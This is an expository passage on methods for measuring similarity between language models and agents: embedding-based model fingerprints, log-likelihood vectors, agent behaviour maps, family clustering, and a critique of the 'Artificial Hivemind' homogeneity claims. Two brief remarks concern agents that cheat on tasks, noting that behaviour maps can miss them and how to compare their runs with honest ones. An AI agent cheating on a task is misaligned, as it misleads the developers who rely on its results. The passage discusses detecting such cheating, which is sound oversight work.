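The theorem proves only that compression preserves this particular distance. Similarity as judged by a person or a pair scorer may not be representable by vectors. A judge's scores for three models could break the triangle inequality, as the pair scorer's did for the three transcripts, and then no vectors could reproduce the scores exactly.

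The biological properties in the paper also follow directly from the definitions. "Inheritance" means that a model derived from another has similar DNA, but Wu and colleagues define derivation as a change that keeps d below a threshold. Whether real fine-tuning is such a small change is an empirical question, which they tested by training Llama 3 8B Instruct on mathematics problems. Its DNA moved by 0.69 after ten examples and by only 0.80 after 10,000. Part of the jump at ten examples could be noise, since the models answered at a temperature of 0.7, so two runs of an unchanged model would also produce different vectors.

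Nobody can compute d over every possible input, so Wu and colleagues ask each model 600 questions, 100 from each of six public datasets, and embed one answer to each. The default encoder produces 4,096 numbers per answer, so joining the embeddings gives a vector of about 2.5 million numbers. A random projection shortens it to 128. The projection is the same for every model, so adding a new model doesn't move the old ones.

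These 128 dimensions are too few for the theorem. For 305 models, the standard version of the lemma that Wu and colleagues cite needs at least 138 dimensions, even for a very weak guarantee. But that figure is for the worst case; a projection to 128 dimensions typically changes a squared distance by about 12%, and their tests showed little improvement beyond that size. More seriously, the theorem is about scores for all possible outputs, while the pipeline compares embeddings of single answers, and no theorem in the paper connects the two.

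Wu and colleagues extracted DNA from 305 open models from 153 organisations. They took 83 related pairs from Hugging Face, which hosts the models and records which ones developers derived from which, and used 83 random pairs as unrelated examples. After training on 80% of the pairs, a classifier distinguished related from unrelated pairs in the rest with an AUROC of 0.979, or 0.992 with a much smaller encoder. PhyloLM, an earlier method based on the probabilities of output tokens, reached 0.788, and guessing that models from the same organisation are related reached 0.606. The method worked even with prompts made of random words, with an AUROC of 0.987.

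Each test used only about 33 pairs, though Wu and colleagues repeated it with five random seeds. Randomly paired models also tend to be very different, so the task was easier than telling a model's parent from the parent's other descendants, which someone checking a licence might need to do.

Wu and colleagues examined the classifier's false positives and concluded that many of these pairs were really related but missing from Hugging Face's records. This is plausible for two generations of Qwen. But their examples also include a small Qwen-based coding model paired with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and Falcon 7B paired with a Qwen coding model. The models in each of these pairs come from different companies, and similar answers alone are weak evidence that one descends from the other.

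### Log-likelihood vectors

An embedding of an answer depends on the encoder, but a developer who can read a model's probabilities doesn't need an encoder. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (Oyama, Yamagiwa and colleagues, 2025) represents each model by the logarithms of the probabilities it assigns to 10,000 fixed texts. The texts average 972 bytes and come from the Pile, a large public collection. The method requires no generated text and no separate comparison for each pair of models. Processing each 7-billion-parameter model took about ten minutes on one graphics card.

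The distances between these vectors are related to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions p and q:

KL(p, q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)]

For language models, the sum covers all possible texts. The KL divergence is the average amount by which p's log-probability exceeds q's, over texts that p generates. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same. However, it isn't symmetric and can violate the triangle inequality, so it is a dissimilarity rather than a metric.

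For example, the agent with two email tools chose them in 70% and 30% of runs last month and equally often this month. The KL divergence from last month to this month is 0.7 log(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.5) = 0.082, and in the other direction it is 0.087.

To see how a squared distance can approximate this, let Y = log [p(x)/q(x)] for a text x generated by p. The KL divergence is the average of Y. The average of e^(−Y) is Σ p(x) · q(x)/p(x), which is 1 because q's probabilities add up to 1. If Y is always small, e^(−Y) is approximately 1 − Y + Y²/2, so the average of Y must be about half the average of Y². The average of Y is then tiny compared with its typical size, so the average of Y² is nearly the same as the variance of Y. Therefore

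2 KL(p, q) ≈ variance of log p(x) − log q(x)

For each fixed text x, log p(x) − log q(x) is the difference between the entries for x in the two models' vectors. Oyama and colleagues subtract each model's average from its vector. The variance of the difference over N texts is then the squared distance between the two centered vectors, divided by N.

The approximation requires the models to be close to each other and to the source of the texts. In the email example, half the variance is 0.086 if the sample contains equal numbers of runs from both months, which is very accurate. But if one agent picks the first tool 99% of the time and another picks it 50% of the time, the KL divergence is 0.64 in one direction and 1.61 in the other. Half the variance is then 0.10 if the sample runs come from the first agent, which is far too low, and 2.64 if they come from the second, which is far too high.

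Oyama and colleagues mapped 1,018 models. The nearest neighbour of Llama 3 8B was a copy that someone else had uploaded, at an estimated KL divergence of 0.003 per text. The nearest neighbour of Google's CodeGemma 2B was a DeepSeek coding model rather than another Gemma model, at an estimated 1,655 per text. That is about 2.5 extra bits for every byte of text, which is hard to believe for two working code models, so the estimate is probably too high. DeepSeek's model may still be the closest.

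The approximation is hard to check directly because nobody can sum over all possible texts. For Llama 2 7B and its chat version, Oyama and colleagues computed the exact divergence for each next-token prediction and summed these divergences over each text. Across texts, the sums had a correlation of 0.89 with a token-by-token version of the squared distance. They also report a correlation of 0.90 across pairs of 287 models, but between the distances and another approximation of the divergence. Because that approximation uses the same log-probabilities and, they say, tends to overestimate the divergence, the second result is more a check of consistency than of accuracy.

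The vectors also predicted models' average scores over six benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.976 between predicted and actual averages on models held out from training. Oyama and colleagues advise reading this figure conservatively, because many of the models share a base and differ only in fine-tuning. A held-out model may therefore have a near-copy in the training set.

### Agent Behavior Maps

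Every language model can be given the same fixed text, but what an agent sees depends on its earlier actions, such as which drawer it opened. In October 2026, Fujikawa and colleagues extended log-likelihood vectors to agents, treating each combination of a model and a harness as a separate agent.

The method starts with recorded trajectories that any agent may have produced. At each step, the new agent's harness builds its usual input from the task, the observations and the past actions. The program then measures the probability that the agent would have taken the recorded action. The agent never acts, so placing it on the map requires no new runs. Its coordinates are the logarithms of these probabilities, minus their average.

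There are two versions, a step version with one coordinate per step and a trajectory version with one coordinate per run, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of that run's steps. Suppose every run has 20 steps. In half the runs, agent A's log-probability is 0.1 higher than agent B's at every step, and in the other half it is 0.1 lower. The step version estimates the KL divergence between the agents' runs as half of 20 × 0.1², or 0.1. The trajectory version adds before squaring and gets half of (20 × 0.1)², or 2.

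Fujikawa and colleagues prove that the distances approximate the KL divergence under two assumptions. The first, locality, is that the two agents can take the same actions in every situation and their log-probabilities for any action differ by at most ε. The second, reference mismatch, is that the recorded runs resemble those each agent would produce, in that the probability of any set of runs differs by at most λ between the recorded source and the agent.

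For the step version, if every run has T steps and the agents' log-probabilities have equal averages, the error is at most

ε³T/6 + λε²T/2

The divergence can't exceed ε²T/2, and the error is at most (ε/3 + λ) times that maximum. With ε and λ both at 0.1, the error is at most 13% of the maximum, which is a useful guarantee. With ε = 1 and λ = 0.5, the limit is 83%, which is almost no guarantee. Even an ε of 1 only allows probabilities to differ by a factor of up to 2.7, and two different models can easily differ by more than that on some action.

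The theorem therefore covers only near-identical agents, so Fujikawa and colleagues tested less similar ones by experiment. Eight models each carried out the same 988 tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. They then had every model score all 7,904 runs to estimate the true divergence for all 28 pairs. The rank correlation between these divergences and the map's estimates was 0.95 for the step version and 0.94 for the trajectory version. But the map's estimates were too large. In the step version, the median estimate was 7.5 times the true divergence, and in the trajectory version it was 74 times.

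The step version's factor stayed between 7.5 and 7.6 as the number of reference runs rose from 100 to 3,200, so the excess comes from the approximation, not sampling noise, and more data doesn't reduce it. Dividing everything by 7.5 would correct the median for these eight models, but the factor may differ for other pairs or tasks. A developer can use the map to find which of two agents is closer to a third, but not to tell whether one pair is twice as far apart as another.

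For many purposes the order is enough. Fujikawa and colleagues placed 100 open-weight models on a map using 500 ALFWorld runs from two of the models. They then predicted each model's success rate on new tasks from the success rates of the other 99. The table shows how closely these predictions, and predictions from parameter count, correlated with the actual rates.

| | Model size | Nearest neighbours on the map | Regression on coordinates | Regression on coordinates and size |
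|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| BFCL (function calls) | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| MiniWoB++ (small web pages) | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.63 |

In ALFWorld, where the reference runs came from, the map was much better than size. On web pages, nearest neighbours on the map did far worse than size, and the best map-based method only matched size. A developer interested in web agents should probably make the map from runs on web pages.

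Models close together on the map also behaved alike when they ran. In ALFWorld, the edit distance from a model to its five nearest neighbours on the map was 0.88 standard deviations smaller than to the other models. The gap was 0.65 for the five models with the closest success rates and 0.40 for the five closest in size. It was still 0.60 when the map neighbours had to come from a different model family. So the map captures something about how agents work as well as how well they perform. The similarity faded by about the 30th neighbour, and each model ran each task only once, so some of the measured differences are due to chance.

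Changing a model's harness shifts its position on the map in a fairly regular way. Suppose letting a model reason before it acts moves it in one direction, and retrieving old steps moves it in another. If the two features together produce the sum of these moves, a developer can estimate the position of a model with both features without scoring that combination. For pairs of features on a customer service test, the median cosine between the predicted and actual moves was 0.90, an angle of about 26 degrees. In ALFWorld it was 0.63, or about 51 degrees, so the predictions there were rough at best.

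The reference runs also limit what the map can reveal about misbehaviour. If none of them contains an opportunity to cheat, an agent that would take such an opportunity can appear next to one that wouldn't. The method also requires log-probabilities for text the agent didn't write, which most closed models don't provide.

### Three measures for 32 models

Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026) went back to embedded answers in *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* so that they could include closed models. They gave 10,000 questions from 13 public benchmarks to 32 models from six families: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Qwen, Llama and Mistral. Each model answered each question once, and the researchers compared the answers using three dissimilarity measures.

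The mean per-prompt distance is the straight-line distance between the embeddings of two models' answers to a question, averaged over all the questions. It satisfies the triangle inequality because the distance for each question does. It is a pseudometric because two different models are at distance zero if their answers have identical embeddings. It averages distances between single answers, so two copies of one model would lie some distance apart if their words were sampled at random. Helm and colleagues' perspective space instead measures a distance between average answers.

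The compressed score starts from the same 10,000 distances for each pair of models. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of these distances that varies most from pair to pair, and this sum is used as the pair's dissimilarity. It may violate the triangle inequality because weights can be negative.

The Gromov–Wasserstein discrepancy ignores which question each answer belongs to. For each model, it takes the table C of cosine dissimilarities between the model's own answers. It then looks for the matching π between the two models' answers that makes the tables agree best:

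minimum over π of Σ (C[a, b] − C′[c, d])² π(a, c) π(b, d)

Here π(a, c) is the amount of answer a that the matching assigns to answer c, and the sum covers all pairs of answers from each model. Suppose one model gives similar answers to questions 1 and 2 but a different answer to question 3, while another gives similar answers to questions 2 and 3 but a different answer to question 1. If the gaps are the same size, the discrepancy is zero, even if the two models disagree about everything. Qiao and colleagues' version has not been proven to be a metric, because it is squared and built on cosine dissimilarities. It also takes a lot of compute, so they used only 256 of the questions.

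| | Models whose nearest neighbour is from the same family | Rank correlation with the mean distance |
|---|---|---|
| Mean per-prompt distance | 21 of 32 | 1 |
| Compressed score | 17 of 32 | 0.92 |
| Gromov–Wasserstein | 14 of 32 | 0.77 |

If nearest neighbours were random, about five of the 32 would come from the same family, so all three measures detect families. Gromov–Wasserstein detects them least well, presumably because it discards what each model said in reply to each question.

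The map changed little when Qiao and colleagues replaced the encoder, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, with each of three much smaller ones. The new distances had rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.93 with the original distances, and 19 to 22 models, depending on the encoder, had a nearest neighbour from their own family. The distances from the three smaller encoders correlated even more closely with one another, at 0.99.

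GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 72B were also outliers with every encoder. GPT-2's position is unsurprising, since it dates from 2019 and wasn't designed to follow instructions. The Qwen model, however, is an ordinary 2024 release. Its position may be due to a fault in how a provider served it, since Qiao and colleagues collected all the answers except GPT-2's through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to other companies. Changing the encoder can't rule this out, because all four encoders processed the same answers.

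The outliers also affect how well the distances appear to fit a family tree. Wu and colleagues drew a tree for their 305 models with neighbour-joining, a method from biology that produces a tree from any set of distances. Qiao and colleagues tested whether the distances between their 32 models fit a tree. Any four models can be split into two pairs in three ways, and adding the distances within the two pairs gives one sum for each way. On a tree, the two largest sums are always equal. Half the gap between them averaged 1.5% of the largest distance on the map, which suggests a good fit, and was 12.5% in the worst case. But the largest distance was 111.8, probably because of the outliers, so the worst case is about 14, roughly twice the distance of 6.8 between the closest two models.

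Qiao and colleagues found that newer models lie closer to models from other families. The correlation between release date and average distance to other families was −0.52, and it stayed between −0.52 and −0.55 with the other encoders. They describe the trend as observational, and it could have several causes. GPT-2 is the oldest model in the study and Qwen2.5 72B is among the older ones, so these two outliers could account for much of the correlation. Most of the questions also have one right answer, so models that get more of them right will agree more often, even if they differ just as much on open-ended requests.

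Companies may also be training on similar data or on one another's outputs, but release dates can't show which explanations are correct. Qiao and colleagues prove that two models will give similar answers on average if each closely matches the distribution of answers it was trained to imitate, if those distributions are similar, and if training covered the kinds of question asked. They measured none of these conditions, so the theorem describes one way models could converge but isn't evidence that these models converged that way.

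## Checking whether the clusters are real

Qiao and colleagues found modest convergence. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had already made a much stronger claim in *Artificial Hivemind*, that language models repeat themselves and one another on open-ended requests as if they shared a mind. The paper won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference (University of Washington's Allen School, 2026). In September 2026, other researchers re-examined the evidence and found flaws in parts of it. Their objections apply to anyone who groups outputs with an encoder and a two-dimensional plot.

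Jiang and colleagues collected 26,000 real requests with many possible good answers, such as requests for jokes or slogans. They picked 100 of these and had more than 70 models answer each one 50 times. An OpenAI encoder turned the answers into vectors. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to a request had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair of models. Answers to unrelated requests, which served as the baseline, had similarities of 0.1 to 0.2.

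In the best-known example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time. On a two-dimensional plot, the answers seemed to form "just two primary clusters", one of river metaphors and the other of weaver metaphors.

Jiang and colleagues worry that people who rely on models for ideas will write and think more alike. They also warn that combining the outputs of several models, as some developers do to get varied training data, may add less variety than expected. Min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety, barely helped, so they concluded that the solution has to come from training.

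### One cluster and a long tail

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the metaphor experiment with 15 mostly newer models and 12 topics. They also analysed 2,150 of the original metaphors about time, which Jiang and colleagues shared with them. Those metaphors came from 43 open-weight models, not the 25 models in the famous plot.

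They began with the plot, which used principal component analysis to show the two directions in which the vectors vary most. In the new data, these two directions accounted for only 25% to 41% of the variance, depending on the topic and encoder, so the plot could hide a lot of structure. Reaching 90% took 60 to 110 directions.

Two clusters can be real even if the gap between them accounts for a small share of the variance. Suppose half the answers sit at −1 in some direction and half at 1, and both groups scatter with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each of 400 other directions. The scatter contributes 400 × 0.01 = 4 to the total variance and the gap contributes 1, so the gap accounts for only 20% of the variance, although the groups are completely separate.

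Next, Schaeffer and colleagues ran three clustering methods on 128-dimensional vectors instead of two-dimensional ones. The first was HDBSCAN. The second fitted overlapping clusters and chose how many to use with a score that penalises extra clusters. The third estimated the number of groups from the eigenvalues used in spectral clustering. The table shows how many groups each method found among the metaphors about time.

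| Method | New answers (750) | Original answers (2,150) | Samples of 750 original answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping clusters | 31 | 42 | 16–18 |
| HDBSCAN | 11 | 5 | 2–3 |
| Spectral | 14 | 4 | 1–3 |

All three methods found more than two groups in the full collections, but two of them found between one and three in the smaller samples of the original answers. Some coarser settings also gave two groups on the full set. The counts depend so heavily on the method, the settings and the sample size that they are weak evidence for any particular number of groups.

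The labels are much better evidence. Claude Fable 5 read each answer and listed what it compared time to, without using embeddings. Of the new answers, 80.5% used a river, 18.4% a sculptor, 16.4% a pickpocket and 13.6% a weaver. The shares add up to more than 100% because some answers offered several metaphors. Of the original answers, 90.2% used a river and 3.3% used weaving, which wasn't the second most common comparison.

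The answers had one dominant metaphor and a long tail of rare ones. Much of the tail in the new data came from 132 answers that listed several metaphors, all from five of the 15 models. Among the 617 answers that used a single metaphor, 85.1% used the river. The effective number of metaphors in these 617 answers, calculated as the exponential of the entropy, was 1.86, compared with 2 for two equally common metaphors.

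The labels therefore contradict the two-cluster description, but they make the models look more alike. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the answers are concentrated. Their counts also depend on how finely the labeller divides metaphors, and would change if "ocean" and "tide" were merged into "river". No plausible merging would make a second metaphor as common as the river, though weavers may have been more common among the 25 models in the original plot.

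### Choosing a fair null comparison

A null comparison gives the similarity we would expect if the claimed effect were absent. Answers to unrelated requests are a poor choice for this comparison here. For example, a blurb for an invented religion and an essay about oxygen differ in topic, vocabulary and format, so almost any two sensible answers to the same request would be more similar to each other, regardless of who wrote them.

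Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. The median similarity was 0.72 for pairs found by clustering embeddings for 50 requests, and 0.70 for pairs found by having Claude Fable 5 label the ideas for 15. Jiang and colleagues reported averages between models of 0.71 to 0.82, so their lowest averages were about the same as the similarity between answers with different ideas.

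The cut-off of 0.8 has the same problem, since 20% of different-idea pairs passed it using labels and 32% using clusters. But under min-p sampling, 61% of the original study's same-request pairs passed, which is 1.9 to 3.1 times the rate for different-idea pairs. If 20% of different-idea pairs pass, at least 51% of the same-request pairs must share an idea, because even if every same-idea pair passes, 0.51 + 0.49 × 0.20 = 0.61. With the 32% figure, the minimum is 43%, so a good deal of repetition remains even under the stricter comparison.

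However, the 61% is for pairs of answers from the same model, while most of the different-idea pairs came from different models. The excess is therefore better evidence that individual models repeat themselves than that different models give similar answers.

Jiang and colleagues also measured resemblance between models in another way. For each request, they pooled 50 answers from each of 25 models and took the 50 most similar. These came from about eight models on average, whereas they would all come from one model if the models never overlapped. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that 50 answers drawn at random would come from about 22 models, since each model has a 12.5% chance of being missed and 25 × 0.875 = 21.9. The observed average of eight lies between one and 22, and nobody knows what the average would be for 25 independent writers.

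Cosine similarity is also only a modest guide to whether two answers share an idea, with a median AUROC of 0.73 in the labelled data. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), people rated 90 pairs of answers. Embedding similarity had a rank correlation of 0.42 with their ratings of shared meaning and 0.14 with their ratings of shared form. Matching the answers sentence by sentence with the same encoder raised the correlation with meaning to 0.61. One pair with a cosine of 0.85 got an overall rating of only 2 out of 5.

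Qiu and colleagues then compared 18 models on 25 measures, using the score

(random distance − distance between models) / (random distance − distance within a model)

The score is 1 if answers from two models are as close as two answers from the same model. Embeddings gave (0.895 − 0.176)/(0.895 − 0.101) = 0.91, and a measure of word overlap gave 0.34. Qiu and colleagues conclude that models say similar things in different words. But most of their random pairs are answers to different requests, so this score has the same weak null comparison. The embedding distance between models was also 74% larger than the distance within a model, which is hard to see from a score of 0.91.

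The trend over time also depends on the measure. Between 2024 and 2026, models became more similar to one another by their embeddings, which fits Qiao and colleagues' result. But models moved apart on 14 of the 21 measures on which the distance between them changed significantly.

### Comparisons with people

"Time is a river" is one of the oldest human metaphors, so models might produce it only because people do. Testing this requires human answers to the same requests, which Jiang and colleagues didn't collect. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but abandoned it because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

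In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) used an existing collection in which about three volunteers had answered each prompt. They had 23 open-weight models answer 390 of these prompts, in 13 languages, 50 times each. Two answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.857, compared with 0.657 for answers from two people.

As Davey and colleagues acknowledge, this compares one model answering repeatedly with several different people. Someone who answered the same question 50 times might be repetitive too. Comparing different models with different people is fairer, and the models scored 0.750. They were more alike than people in 12 of the 13 languages, all except Basque. The smallest models wrote incoherent text in some languages, which lowers the similarity without adding any ideas. A developer should therefore read a sample before treating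 low similarity as variety.

Length could also affect the result. The models' answers averaged 2,337 characters and the people's 585, and longer answers may cover more of the same standard points. When Davey and colleagues cut every answer to 500 characters, the gap between one model and several people hardly changed, either with a different encoder or with a measure that counts only shared four-character strings. But they didn't repeat the fairer comparison with shortened answers or another encoder. The gap of 0.093 between models and people is therefore evidence of convergence, but its size is uncertain.

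In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) compared answers from 105 models without using embeddings. Parikh asked the models for a one-word example of each of 95 categories, such as trees, and in one further prompt asked them to pick any word. Most models answered each prompt eight times, and two answers counted as the same only if the words matched, apart from plurals and spelling variants. For 28 of the 96 prompts, a single answer made up at least 80% of the total. For trees, 95% of answers were "oak". When the models could pick any word, 46% of answers were "serendipity". "Oak" was just as common when Parikh removed the one-word limit, so the limit didn't cause that preference.

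For 20 categories, Parikh compared the models with American students who had listed examples around 2004, before chatbots could have written the answers. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students' first responses. Only 31% of students named an oak first. The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of the 20 categories.

Parikh says this isn't a matched experiment either, because the students were listing as many examples as they could. Wording can also matter a great deal. "Diamond" made up 30% of answers when the prompt asked for a gemstone and 88% when it asked for a precious stone. (Parikh used the students' wording for this comparison.) The census is still the clearest evidence that different models make the same choices, at least when the choice is a single word, but it doesn't measure how similar their stories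 or essays are.

None of these studies provides enough human answers to the original requests to show how much of the similarity is unusual. The models repeat themselves, and different models often have the same most common answer. It remains unsettled whether their answers to creative requests are much less varied than those of a comparable group of human writers.

### Measuring an improvement

The choice of measure also affects the argument about solutions. Schaeffer and colleagues object that the failure of min-p is not evidence against other methods that don't require retraining, and that there is little evidence that min-p increases variety. They tried five new wordings of the metaphor prompt. Telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery worked best and more than tripled a measure of how many directions the embeddings spread over, from 13.8 to 44.8.

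But the effective number of ideas, counted from labels, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. Parikh found something similar when asking 44 models for an unusual fruit. The models named 12 different fruits instead of four, but durian and rambutan made up 78% of the answers. A developer who tracked only the spread of the embeddings would overestimate how much a new prompt had helped.

Parikh also provides some of the evidence about training that Jiang and colleagues lacked. Three open models with published checkpoints moved most towards the common answers during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns from example responses. Part of this shift was just the models learning to answer questions, and the base models already tended to rank the common answers highly.

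### Five checks

The dispute suggests five checks for a developer who finds a striking cluster of transcripts or models:

- Choose a null comparison that differs only in the claimed effect. Jiang and colleagues' baseline also differed in topic. A developer who suspects that agents share a way of cheating should compare their runs with honest runs of the same task, not with runs of other tasks.
- Cluster the vectors before projecting them onto a plane. The two-cluster claim relied on a plot that discarded most of the variance. The developer should also vary the settings and the sample size, since a group that disappears in a random half of the data may not be real.
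- Repeat the analysis with a second encoder. Schaeffer and colleagues got consistent results with one from Google, and Qiao and colleagues' map also survived a change of encoder. This guards against the quirks of one encoder but not against faults they share, which is why Davey and colleagues also counted shared strings of characters.
- Label a sample from the text alone. This is how Schaeffer and colleagues discovered that the weaver was rare. They also checked whether identical answers in different batches got identical labels, and in the new data 98% of such pairs did. A labeller who sees the clusters first may simply describe them.
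- Choose the test cases before looking at the results. Time turned out to be the least varied of the 12 topics when Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers from the same model, with an average similarity of 0.85, compared with 0.74 for food. By the labels, the most common idea took 68% of answers about time but only 23% of those about nature.
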